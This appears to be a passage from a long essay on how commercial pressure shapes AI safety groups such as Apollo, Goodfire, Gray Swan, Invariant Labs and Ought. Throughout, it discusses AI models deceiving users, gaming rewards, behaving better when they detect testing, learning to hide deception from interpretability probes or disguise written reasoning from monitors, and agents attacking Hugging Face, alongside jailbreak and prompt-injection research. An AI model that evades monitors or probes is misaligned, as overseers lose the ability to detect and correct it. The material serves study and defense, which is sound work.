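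Apollo says on its home page that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month. Reports from monitoring at that scale would be valuable because they could reveal rare behavior that a laboratory would probably miss. Suppose an agent seriously deceives its user in one session out of 100,000. A laboratory that ran 1,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing a case, while a product that covered a million sessions would encounter about ten. If the monitor caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, it would produce nine real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. Apollo would have to pay people to review these flags and do the research, and customers would have to agree to let their private code leave their own companies.

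It is also unclear how much of Watcher's development concerns scheming. In a hiring post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers care about extreme risks, Apollo Research said Watcher was one of the few security products that also tackled problems such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. It gives customers more ordinary examples, such as an agent that gains permissions it shouldn't have or sends data to the wrong place. Both descriptions can be true, but if customers mainly buy Watcher to stop data leaks, its engineers will hear much more about leaks than about scheming.

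In the same hiring post, Apollo advertised four product jobs and said that applicants didn't need a formal background in AI safety, which is some evidence that the company is bringing new people into the field. Apollo also said that its main obstacle in monitoring was a lack of people. Some of the people it hires may well come from other safety groups.

Building monitors seems to have given Apollo another service to offer AI developers. In July it reported on an attempt to find weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic's system for deciding whether Claude Code may take its next action. It ran a similar test on OpenAI's Codex auto-review in September and has been working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found. Improving these systems could protect far more people than the number who buy Watcher.

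The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest that a nonprofit without a product wouldn't have. Auto mode and Watcher Live do much the same job, so Apollo looks for flaws in systems that compete with its own. It has a commercial reason to find them, which is useful in a tester, but it might also be tempted to exaggerate them or keep the best solutions for Watcher. Nothing in its reports so far suggests it has done either.

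### The move inside AI companies

By autumn Apollo was changing direction again. It said it was moving away from testing developers' monitors from outside and would mainly do "embedded evaluations", in which its staff work inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an outsider with access only to the finished model can't check those.

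In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They would examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *About Apollo* now describes embedded evaluations as central to Apollo's mission.

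This work would be an odd choice for Apollo ten months after the conversion if selling Watcher had taken over the organization, because a team that spends four months on one company's models can't easily turn the work into software for thousands of customers. But it also strengthens Apollo's relationship with OpenAI, and a reputation for understanding dangerous agents presumably helps to sell a monitor.

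Nonprofits were moving in the same direction, so the conversion is an even less likely cause. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four groups that OpenAI chose for its first embedded assessments. Apollo and Goodfire are companies, while METR, which tests advanced models, and Transluce, a research laboratory, are nonprofits. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors again. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

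These assignments overlap so much that it would be hard to tell from the topics alone which groups have shareholders. This suggests that access and recent incidents have influenced the choice of problem at least as much as legal form has. It doesn't prove that shareholders make no difference, because OpenAI chose the groups and agreed on the topics with them.

Transluce also shows that a group can build a tool without becoming a company. Its Docent software helps analyze how AI agents behave, much like Apollo's Watcher Analyze. The two groups differ more in the organizations they have built around these tools. Apollo has advertised for product engineers and for someone to work directly with customers, which makes sense if it wants to supervise coding agents at multinational companies. A research laboratory that wants other researchers to use its software needs far fewer such staff.

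METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says METR followed this policy when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR can therefore investigate OpenAI without worrying about losing a fee, but it still depends on OpenAI for access and on donors for salaries.

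### University groups that already had buyers

Three university spinoffs were more commercial at the start than Apollo was. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, a former student. Singer had studied how machine-learning systems fail when their inputs are corrupted or deliberately misleading. The company sold software for testing models and a "firewall" that blocked dangerous inputs and outputs. It continued to publish research. In 2023, for example, its researchers and colleagues at Yale described a way to use one language model to search automatically for prompts that get past another's safeguards.

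Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. In January 2025, the group worked with the University of Pennsylvania and reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. That spring, a Cisco team under Singer released the weights of a language model designed to help security analysts. The release contributed to open research, but the model was meant to protect computer networks, not to protect AI from attack, which was Singer's original work. The change makes sense for a company whose customers mostly buy network security.

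Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon University. Its founders, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, had helped show in 2023 that a computer could find strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings found using freely available models often worked on commercial ones. The company sells automated attacks and filters to block them, and it pays members of the public to attack AI agents in online competitions.

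Those competitions are the best example here of commercial work contributing to research. In one, which Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The organizers published the results in 2025. Developers get their agents tested, and researchers learn which attacks work. It helps that a successful attack, unlike undetected scheming, is usually obvious.

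Researchers from ETH Zurich founded Invariant Labs. In 2024 they helped create AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. It measures whether instructions hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email, can take control of the agent. The company sold tools for inspecting agents and limiting what they could do. In 2025 it publicized a related attack, which hides malicious instructions in the description of a software tool, and released a free scanner to detect it. Snyk, which sells security software to programmers, bought the company that June. Invariant was independent too briefly for a useful comparison of how much it published before and after the sale.

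All three groups began by researching attacks on AI systems. Companies were already used to paying for protection from attacks, so the groups could sell something close to their original research without first persuading customers that the problem existed. This fits the argument that commercial value and safety value are most likely to coincide in security. But it also makes the three groups weak evidence about what would happen to a group that studied a problem nobody wanted to pay for.

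### Ought's change of question

Ought started in 2018 as a nonprofit studying how people could supervise AI systems whose answers they couldn't judge. Its main idea was to divide a hard question into pieces small enough for someone to check each one without seeing the rest. If that worked, people could trust a complicated answer because they had checked the reasoning behind it. Ought first tested this with volunteers and contractors, then with language models.

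Ought needed a realistic task to try the idea on, and chose scientific research. Its assistant, Elicit, searches for papers, summarizes them and extracts details into a table. At first the product helped the original research. In January 2023, Ought published a method in which researchers inspect each step of a model's reasoning, find the one that fails and break it into smaller steps. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, this raised accuracy from 25% to 65%.

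Elicit became a separate PBC that September with $9 million from investors. The round was led by Fifty Years, which later led Apollo's round under the name 50Y. Elicit found many users among scientists and companies that review a lot of literature. Since then, most of its published work has been about how accurately the product finds papers and extracts information from them, rather than how to supervise AI systems more capable than the people checking them.

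The two subjects are related, since a scientist who can check where each claim came from is supervising an AI in a small way. But Elicit's customers want correct tables, and will probably accept whichever method produces them most cheaply. If a newer language model can do the whole task in one step, the company has little reason to keep dividing it into checkable steps, even though Ought cared most about that part. Better models may also have made the original approach less promising, so the change of topic can't be attributed entirely to customers.

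Apollo kept separate teams for scheming and governance when it started selling a monitor, and philanthropists still pay for part of that work. Ought had shifted most of its effort to its product before the company was formed, so no comparable group was left to continue work on its original question. Some questions don't lead to a product. Sequent Research, founded in June 2026 to work on alignment theory and related problems, began as a nonprofit, as Hobbhahn would have recommended for such work.

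## Interpretability as a business, the case of Goodfire

For years interpretability looked like another research question that wouldn't lead to a product. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared it to recovering readable source code from a finished program. They hoped it would help explain existing language models' safety problems, find new problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Others wanted developers to use it as an independent check, looking inside a model trained to behave well for deception that ordinary tests had missed. None of this gave most businesses a reason to pay for interpretability, since a shop can judge its chatbot by its answers without knowing how the chatbot arrived at them.

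Goodfire, which started in 2024, planned to sell its work from the start. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, had argued the year before that companies could bring new talent and money to alignment. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind and left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability useful, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. The founders raised $7 million in a first round led by Lightspeed Ventures and planned to turn their research into a product for open source models, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*. So Goodfire, unlike Apollo, has no nonprofit period to compare with its later work.

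Goodfire's early tool, Ember, let developers inspect and steer a model, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. This kind of steering often starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to legal language and another to rudeness. A developer can turn a feature up or down while the model is running, without retraining it.

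In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the platform the company was selling by then, which it calls a "model design environment". Customers can use it to change how a model behaves and to monitor the model in service. They can also use it for scientific discovery, by finding out what a model has learned about the world that people don't know yet.

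Scientific discovery brought interpretability a kind of customer that safety researchers weren't writing about in 2021. Some models now outperform experts in parts of biology, and their owners want to know how. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had built from epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active) and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft. Some of the methods may also help protect against deceptive AI, though that isn't what a hospital is paying for. Hobbhahn hoped for this kind of overlap, where one technique serves both a common problem and a dangerous one.

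Goodfire also kept publishing research with no obvious customer. In the first eleven days of June 2026, it released a method for predicting what a model will learn from a set of training data, a monitor that detects when a model notices it is being tested, and a study of why larger models learn more.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's most disputed program is "intentional design", which uses interpretability during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a model trained on math solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate, and with ordinary training the developer has to accept both changes or neither.

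To separate the lessons, Goodfire calculates how strongly a piece of text pushes on each of the model's features:

score of feature i = average over tokens t of aᵢ(t) × (vᵢ · g(t))

Here aᵢ(t) is the feature's activity at token t, and vᵢ is the direction that represents the feature in the model's internal activity. The gradient, g(t), describes how the model's error would change if that internal activity changed. Suppose a text has two tokens, and a pirate-slang feature has an activity of 2 at the first and 0 at the second. If vᵢ · g is −0.3 at the first token, the score is (−0.6 + 0)/2, or −0.3. The negative sign means a stronger pirate-slang feature would have reduced the error, so training will tend to strengthen it.

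The features have plain-language labels, so software can match them to a complaint such as "stop talking like a pirate". McGrath also imagines a language model reading every training example and using a written constitution to decide what the model being trained should learn from each.

Preventing a model from learning an unwanted trait is harder than detecting that the training data teaches it. Deleting the pirate direction from each update, the obvious method, eventually fails because training on the text still rewards pirate slang, and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath's principle is therefore to avoid working against the training process. Preventative steering, a technique that inspired Goodfire, artificially adds the unwanted trait during training so that the model can fit the pirate text without having to learn the trait. The developer stops adding it after training.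 McGrath says that Goodfire's current techniques mostly handle relatively simple behaviors.

### A test on false claims

Goodfire's main public demonstration uses a simpler method. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They asked Gemma for long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out the factual claims and check them with a web search. Checking every claim this way throughout training would have been expensive, so they used Gemini's results to train probes that estimate whether a claim is false from Gemma's internal activity.

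When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the good ones. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of every 100 false claims the original would have made, the trained model avoided 10 on its own. It avoided another 35 because Goodfire inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Another 13 were withdrawn or corrected. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

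With the same monitor and its own corrections inserted, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without any reinforcement learning. A customer worried about training on internal signals could therefore skip that training and keep roughly half of the benefit. The 58% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final results with the same prompts and tools. Any false claim that Gemini tends to mark as true could have passed both stages, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

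### Could a model learn to hide?

The critics worry mainly that a model trained to satisfy a probe will learn to evade it. According to a reply in the discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, selection pressure moves into whatever parts of the model the researchers don't understand. The model would then look honest in both its internals and its behavior, and the developer would have lost the probe as an independent check.

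Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 out of 1,000 training runs would produce a deceptive model. A probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If the developer uses the probe only as a test, 20 deceptive and 760 honest models pass. If the developer instead trains against the probe, and 120 of the deceptive models become honest while the other 80 learn to hide, all 1,000 pass. The last two rows add a second, different test, which also wrongly flags 5% of honest models.

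| Use of the probe | Deceptive models produced | Deceptive share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| As a test only | 200 | 2.6% |
| In training, with no other test | 80 | 8.0% |
| In training, then a second test that catches 80% of hidden deception | 80 | 1.8% |
| In training, then a second test that catches 20% of hidden deception | 80 | 6.8% |

Training against the probe produces fewer deceptive models but makes passing its test less reassuring. McGrath proposes using interpretability tools that need little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. The critics fear that a model that has learned to hide deception from one tool can also hide it from others. McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent ideas, which would limit their independence.

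Some evidence supports the critics. McGrath acknowledges that models learn to fool a probe when developers naively train against it. In a discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a critic also pointed to OpenAI's finding that models can learn to disguise their written reasoning when training penalizes its content. This finding supports the critics only by analogy, since hiding a thought in writing may be easier than hiding it from every internal probe.

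In the hallucination study, Goodfire tried to keep the trained model from fooling the reward probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's text, and the probes read the copy's internal activity. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own internal activity unless the text also changes. After training, the probes selected good corrections about equally well on the frozen copy and on the trained model. Gemini also found fewer false claims in the text, so the improvement didn't come only from fooling the probes.

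This is good evidence for one fairly safe design. A probe on a frozen copy works much like the reward model in RLHF, since it scores text and the model in training can't alter it. The study provides much less evidence about methods that change a model's internals directly or retrain the probe repeatedly. Hallucination is also an easy case, because a model can earn the reward by admitting a mistake. A model with a goal its developers didn't intend might find it easier to hide the goal than to give it up. Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that even their safeguard would fail with more training.

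According to the LessWrong post *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to…*, the danger also varies with the behavior, depending on how strong the training pressure is and whether the model can disguise the relevant features without damaging its thinking.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends research on training with internal signals but is unsure whether developers should ever use it on their most advanced models. Nanda doesn't know, for instance, whether a developer could train a new probe after the model had learned to evade the first. A critic replied that developers will adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide from probes, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thought an outsider could easily run that experiment, and would probably assign it to a trainee. An outside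 test would help because a company selling the method has less reason to look for its failures.

The two sides also disagreed about who Goodfire's customers would be. The critics feared that it would sell these methods to the leading AI developers. Nanda thought that would be a bad business, because there were only about five possible customers and none would pay more than perhaps $25 million for something they could rediscover themselves. Five sales at that price would bring in $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's February valuation. Nanda thought companies that adapt open models were a better market. One critic still couldn't see how investors expected Goodfire to make a profit except by helping to train the most advanced models.

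### Readable neurons and a possible buyer

In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neural networks might be much easier to read than most researchers believed. The usual view, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. This was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those concepts. Cammarata thinks that he and others misread the early evidence, and that most of the apparent mixtures come from neurons that first detected one thing and later came to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

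Cammarata's team estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since then, and Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. He presents the idea that most neurons have one main job as a working hypothesis.

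Some readers called it a historic advance, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as an outsider can know the job title of nearly everyone in a company without knowing how the company will decide something.

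In November, a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would fire. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the model's error by only 2.9%, according to testingthewaters, who also notes that nobody knows whether the results hold for AI developers' private models. Goodfire sells tools for reading models, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. But it has also put an atlas of neurons online, where skeptics can look for counterexamples.

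By then OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The talks covered a partnership as well as an acquisition, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

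Nanda's estimate of $25 million was for a technique, so the price doesn't refute it. A buyer would also have acquired the staff and their future discoveries, and kept both from competitors. But the talks weaken the idea that only applied work attracts money, because Cammarata's research is among the most basic in interpretability. They also suggest that the breaches did more to attract a buyer than any sales pitch had.

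A sale to OpenAI would have conflicted with another of Goodfire's aims, independent research that works across AI developers, which Ho argues for in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire and would presumably hesitate to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine its models. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* still listed Goodfire among the outside groups that would assess OpenAI's work, so the two companies were separate then.

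### DeepMind changed course too

Investors may not be the reason Goodfire turned from explaining models to improving them, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn during 2025 without becoming a company or looking for customers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team says it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks and will work on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI. It measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

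The team's reasons were mostly scientific. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but couldn't say what a better reconstruction was useful for. When it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, it had expected probes built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

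An experiment at Anthropic supported the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in existing tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the internal direction associated with that recognition while the model ran, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

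McGrath describes a similar loss of enthusiasm in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, emphasizing a move away from sparse autoencoders towards the more complicated geometric shapes in which models represent concepts. McGrath also thinks training gives interpretability a useful measure of success, because researchers can see whether their tools produce the model they wanted. DeepMind makes much the same argument for proxy tasks.

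| Change | Goodfire | DeepMind's team | How much customers could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less faith in sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Progress measured on practical tasks | Yes | Yes | Little, except the choice of task |
| Using internal signals in training | A central program | One research interest | Perhaps why it became central |
| Biology | A product line | Not part of the plan | Probably a lot |
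| Reading whole networks | Renewed effort | Less effort | Little, since it runs the other way |

DeepMind isn't a perfect comparison. Google sells AI, so its researchers may feel commercial pressure even though the team has nothing of its own to sell. The two groups also influence each other. McGrath once worked at DeepMind, and he thanks Nanda for comments on the intentional design essay. Shared enthusiasm could have shifted the research of both, whether or not the science justified it. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that researchers must choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. If that criticism is right, researchers can drift towards measurable results even when they have no customers.

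Customer demand may not fully explain even Goodfire's work in biology. McGrath had already helped extract new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teach them to a grandmaster, so the interest in learning from models predates the company. Customer demand probably does explain why that interest became a product line and why much of it now concerns medicine.

I think customers had the most influence on which problems Goodfire uses to demonstrate its methods. After hallucinations, Prasad and colleagues wanted to try feature rewards on flattery and wordy code, which customers notice. DeepMind's examples were hidden goals and models that behave better when tested, which customers seldom see. Goodfire's June monitor is an exception, since it was for models that notice tests, but it has a market among AI developers, who need to know whether they can trust their own test results.

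## What companies and evaluators publish about AI safety

Goodfire may choose its test problems with customers in mind, but one company's choices can't show whether the whole industry neglects problems that customers don't see. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of a stated 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research. They concluded that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses of AI or with harms that appear once people are using it.

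### Counting the papers

Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a language model to select the papers about safety or reliability, based on titles and abstracts, and to assign each to one of eight subjects, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias.

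A language model can sort thousands of papers cheaply, but even a low error rate can add many unrelated papers to the safety count when most of the papers are about something else. Suppose that 1,000 of 8,000 papers are about safety. A model that recognizes 90% of them and mislabels 4% of the other 7,000 would count 1,180 safety papers, and 280 of those, nearly a quarter, would be about something else. The comparison between companies and universities would also be less accurate if companies mentioned safety more readily in their abstracts.

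Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This shrinks the sample by about two-fifths, to 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. It prevents a paper with one Google employee among 40 authors from counting as a Google paper. But it also treats all authors as equal, so a company whose researcher led a project with seven university colleagues would get credit for an eighth of the paper.

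The stated total of 9,439 papers seems to count the safety papers twice. Strauss and colleagues list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers before dividing the credit, for a total of 8,261. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439. If they were counted twice, safety research is 14% of the sample instead of 12%, which doesn't change much.

Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63%, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. The company averages mostly describe Google, and would barely change if Anthropic dropped a subject. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model, so the study misses much of what companies publish about testing. The InstructGPT paper seems to be missing too. It had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers in the study had 17,709 in total. Including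 it would strengthen the finding that company papers are cited more, but the omission shows that one paper can greatly change a company's citation count.

### Inside the 4%

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, the great majority of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues found the high-stakes papers with a separate keyword search, which also picked up many papers that aren't safety research, such as any on summarizing financial reports. By the study's figures, roughly 40% of the high-stakes papers were also safety papers. These make up about one in six safety papers, so the neglect is less extreme than it appears from the 4% figure.

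The two groups also differ by subject in ways that the totals hide. The table converts the counts into papers per 1,000.

| Subject of the keyword search | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
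| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Universities devote a clearly larger share of their papers than companies do to medicine, finance and misinformation. Without those three subjects, companies have the larger share, at about 2.9% of their papers compared with 2.2% for universities. Universities have medical and business schools, so their lead in medicine and finance may have little to do with what companies want to avoid.

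Relative to their output, companies wrote about false claims and coding errors twice as often as universities did. This fits a commercial explanation, because customers notice such mistakes and complain. The row on flattery, persuasion and addiction fits that explanation badly. A company that profits when people keep talking to its chatbot has more reason to avoid these subjects than almost any others, yet companies and universities wrote about them at the same low rate. But the numbers are tiny, with about six company papers and 16 university papers in five years, and none covered addiction or attachment to chatbots. Some of these papers may have nothing to do with users, because the keywords included "reward hacking", which often means a model cheating in training.

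The study ended a month before OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users, and companies may have published more on the subject since. A keyword search would also miss a paper on lonely teenagers and chatbots that used none of the keywords.

### Profit, ideology or access

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, which puts unlikely but catastrophic dangers from AI ahead of harms that are already happening. Both explanations fit the growth of company research on alignment, a term they use for the fine-tuning and feedback training (including RLHF) that turn a raw model into a product. A company might publish more of this work because it fears losing control of AI, or because the work makes chatbots easier to sell. Sorting research into eight broad subjects doesn't distinguish between these motives.

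Universities sell no chatbots, yet they neglect most of the same harms, which is hard to explain by commercial motives alone. But their researchers also can't see how people use chatbots. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developers have the conversation logs, safety incident reports and fine-tuning data. A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it needs months of real conversations, and the company that holds them has good reasons not to share them, including its users' privacy. Commercial secrecy could therefore be holding back research even by people with no commercial motive, much as Celera's contracts held back research on genes.

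This would also help explain why universities do better in medicine, where a researcher can test a model on a hospital's own cases without asking the model's developer for anything. The study didn't test this explanation, and its authors have a stake in the subject, since they work for or with the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more.

Filters are a clearer example of a gap between what companies do and what they publish. Moderation and filtering are among the most widely used safety measures, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on them in the whole database. It makes sense for companies to withhold some of this work, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. But Anthropic's papers on its weapons filters suggest that a company can still publish quite a lot.

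Delaney, Guest and Williams had earlier examined more directly what companies stood to gain. Their *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, not work on harms such as biased hiring. They then considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulators or make its products more useful.

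One forecast was that companies would keep neglecting three areas: the safety of many AI systems interacting, new AI designs that allow stronger guarantees, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study how misbehavior arises. The forecast already looks too pessimistic about model organisms. DeepMind's interpretability team now practices on models with hidden goals, and OpenAI helped Apollo plant false beliefs in copies of o3 in a similar experiment, though neither project has an obvious customer.

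Strauss and colleagues report that their results broadly confirm this earlier map, but the two counts aren't independent because part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI came from the map.

### Late papers and missing ones

A count of published papers leaves out those a company withholds. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a 2025 Financial Times report by Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. Another possible cause they mention is that DeepMind had taken on the Gemini chatbot and was no longer purely a research laboratory, which leaves the people building Gemini less time to write papers.

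Even with an accurate count of papers, it takes more than one year of data to distinguish a delay from a permanent loss. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year, spread evenly, and publishes each immediately. If, starting in January, it holds half of them for six months, it will publish 75 that year and 100 the next, when the papers held over from the first year come out. If it instead suppresses a quarter of its papers permanently, it will publish 75 in both years. Strauss and colleagues had only one year of falling output, which fits either case. The decline was also fairly broad, so a database's delay in recording new papers could explain part of it.

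Neither the embargo nor the decline was specific to safety research. A six-month delay would do less harm to a paper on the theory of interpretability than to one about a flaw in a model in current use, because the model may have been replaced by the time the paper appears.

Some of the most useful material for safety researchers does not appear in papers. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but when OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024, it decided to show users only a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning. The last is a safety reason. A model trained to make its reasoning presentable might learn to hide what a monitor needs to see, so OpenAI wanted to avoid such training, which may leave the raw text unfit for customers. The competitive reason is that rivals could use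 the raw reasoning to train their own models. Unlike the safety reason, this is also a reason to withhold it from researchers, since anything they publish can reach a rival.

By OpenAI's own account, hiding models' reasoning makes outside research harder. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave several outside groups direct access to models' reasoning before release. This let them spot scheming, or models deliberately doing badly on a test, when the answers alone might not have revealed it. As a compromise, OpenAI lets selected outsiders read the reasoning under contracts that determine what everyone else learns.

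### What a tester could publish in 2025

OpenAI published extracts from some of those contracts in November 2025. Testers could use their work for research and publication if the use wasn't commercial, it revealed no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approved each publication in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and named reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that came out after such a review. Reviewing for accuracy gives a company more room to object than reviewing for confidentiality does, because people can honestly disagree about whether a description of a model is accurate.

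The definition of "confidential" was also broad, and included anything a tester had found by using a model that was still unreleased when the tester wanted to publish. In one extract, it included the terms of the agreement itself, so a tester would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it couldn't disclose. In another extract, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, which stayed confidential for as long as they were secret. That protection can last longer than a patent and doesn't require describing the secret, as one would expect under the bargaining model of disclosure from a company whose methods are hard to patent.

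The ban on commercial use would have affected companies more than nonprofits. A nonprofit that found a new kind of deception could publish the finding, with approval. A company might also want to build a detector for it into a product it sells, which would have required a separate agreement. The extracts were only illustrations, so they don't show which groups had signed which terms.

OpenAI offered to pay all of its outside assessors, though some declined on principle. It said payment never depended on the results. This rules out the most direct kind of influence, but a tester who relies on the income could still worry about whether OpenAI will hire them again.

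### Four groups inside OpenAI

The terms for independent evaluators changed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for independent evaluations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could ask for redactions.

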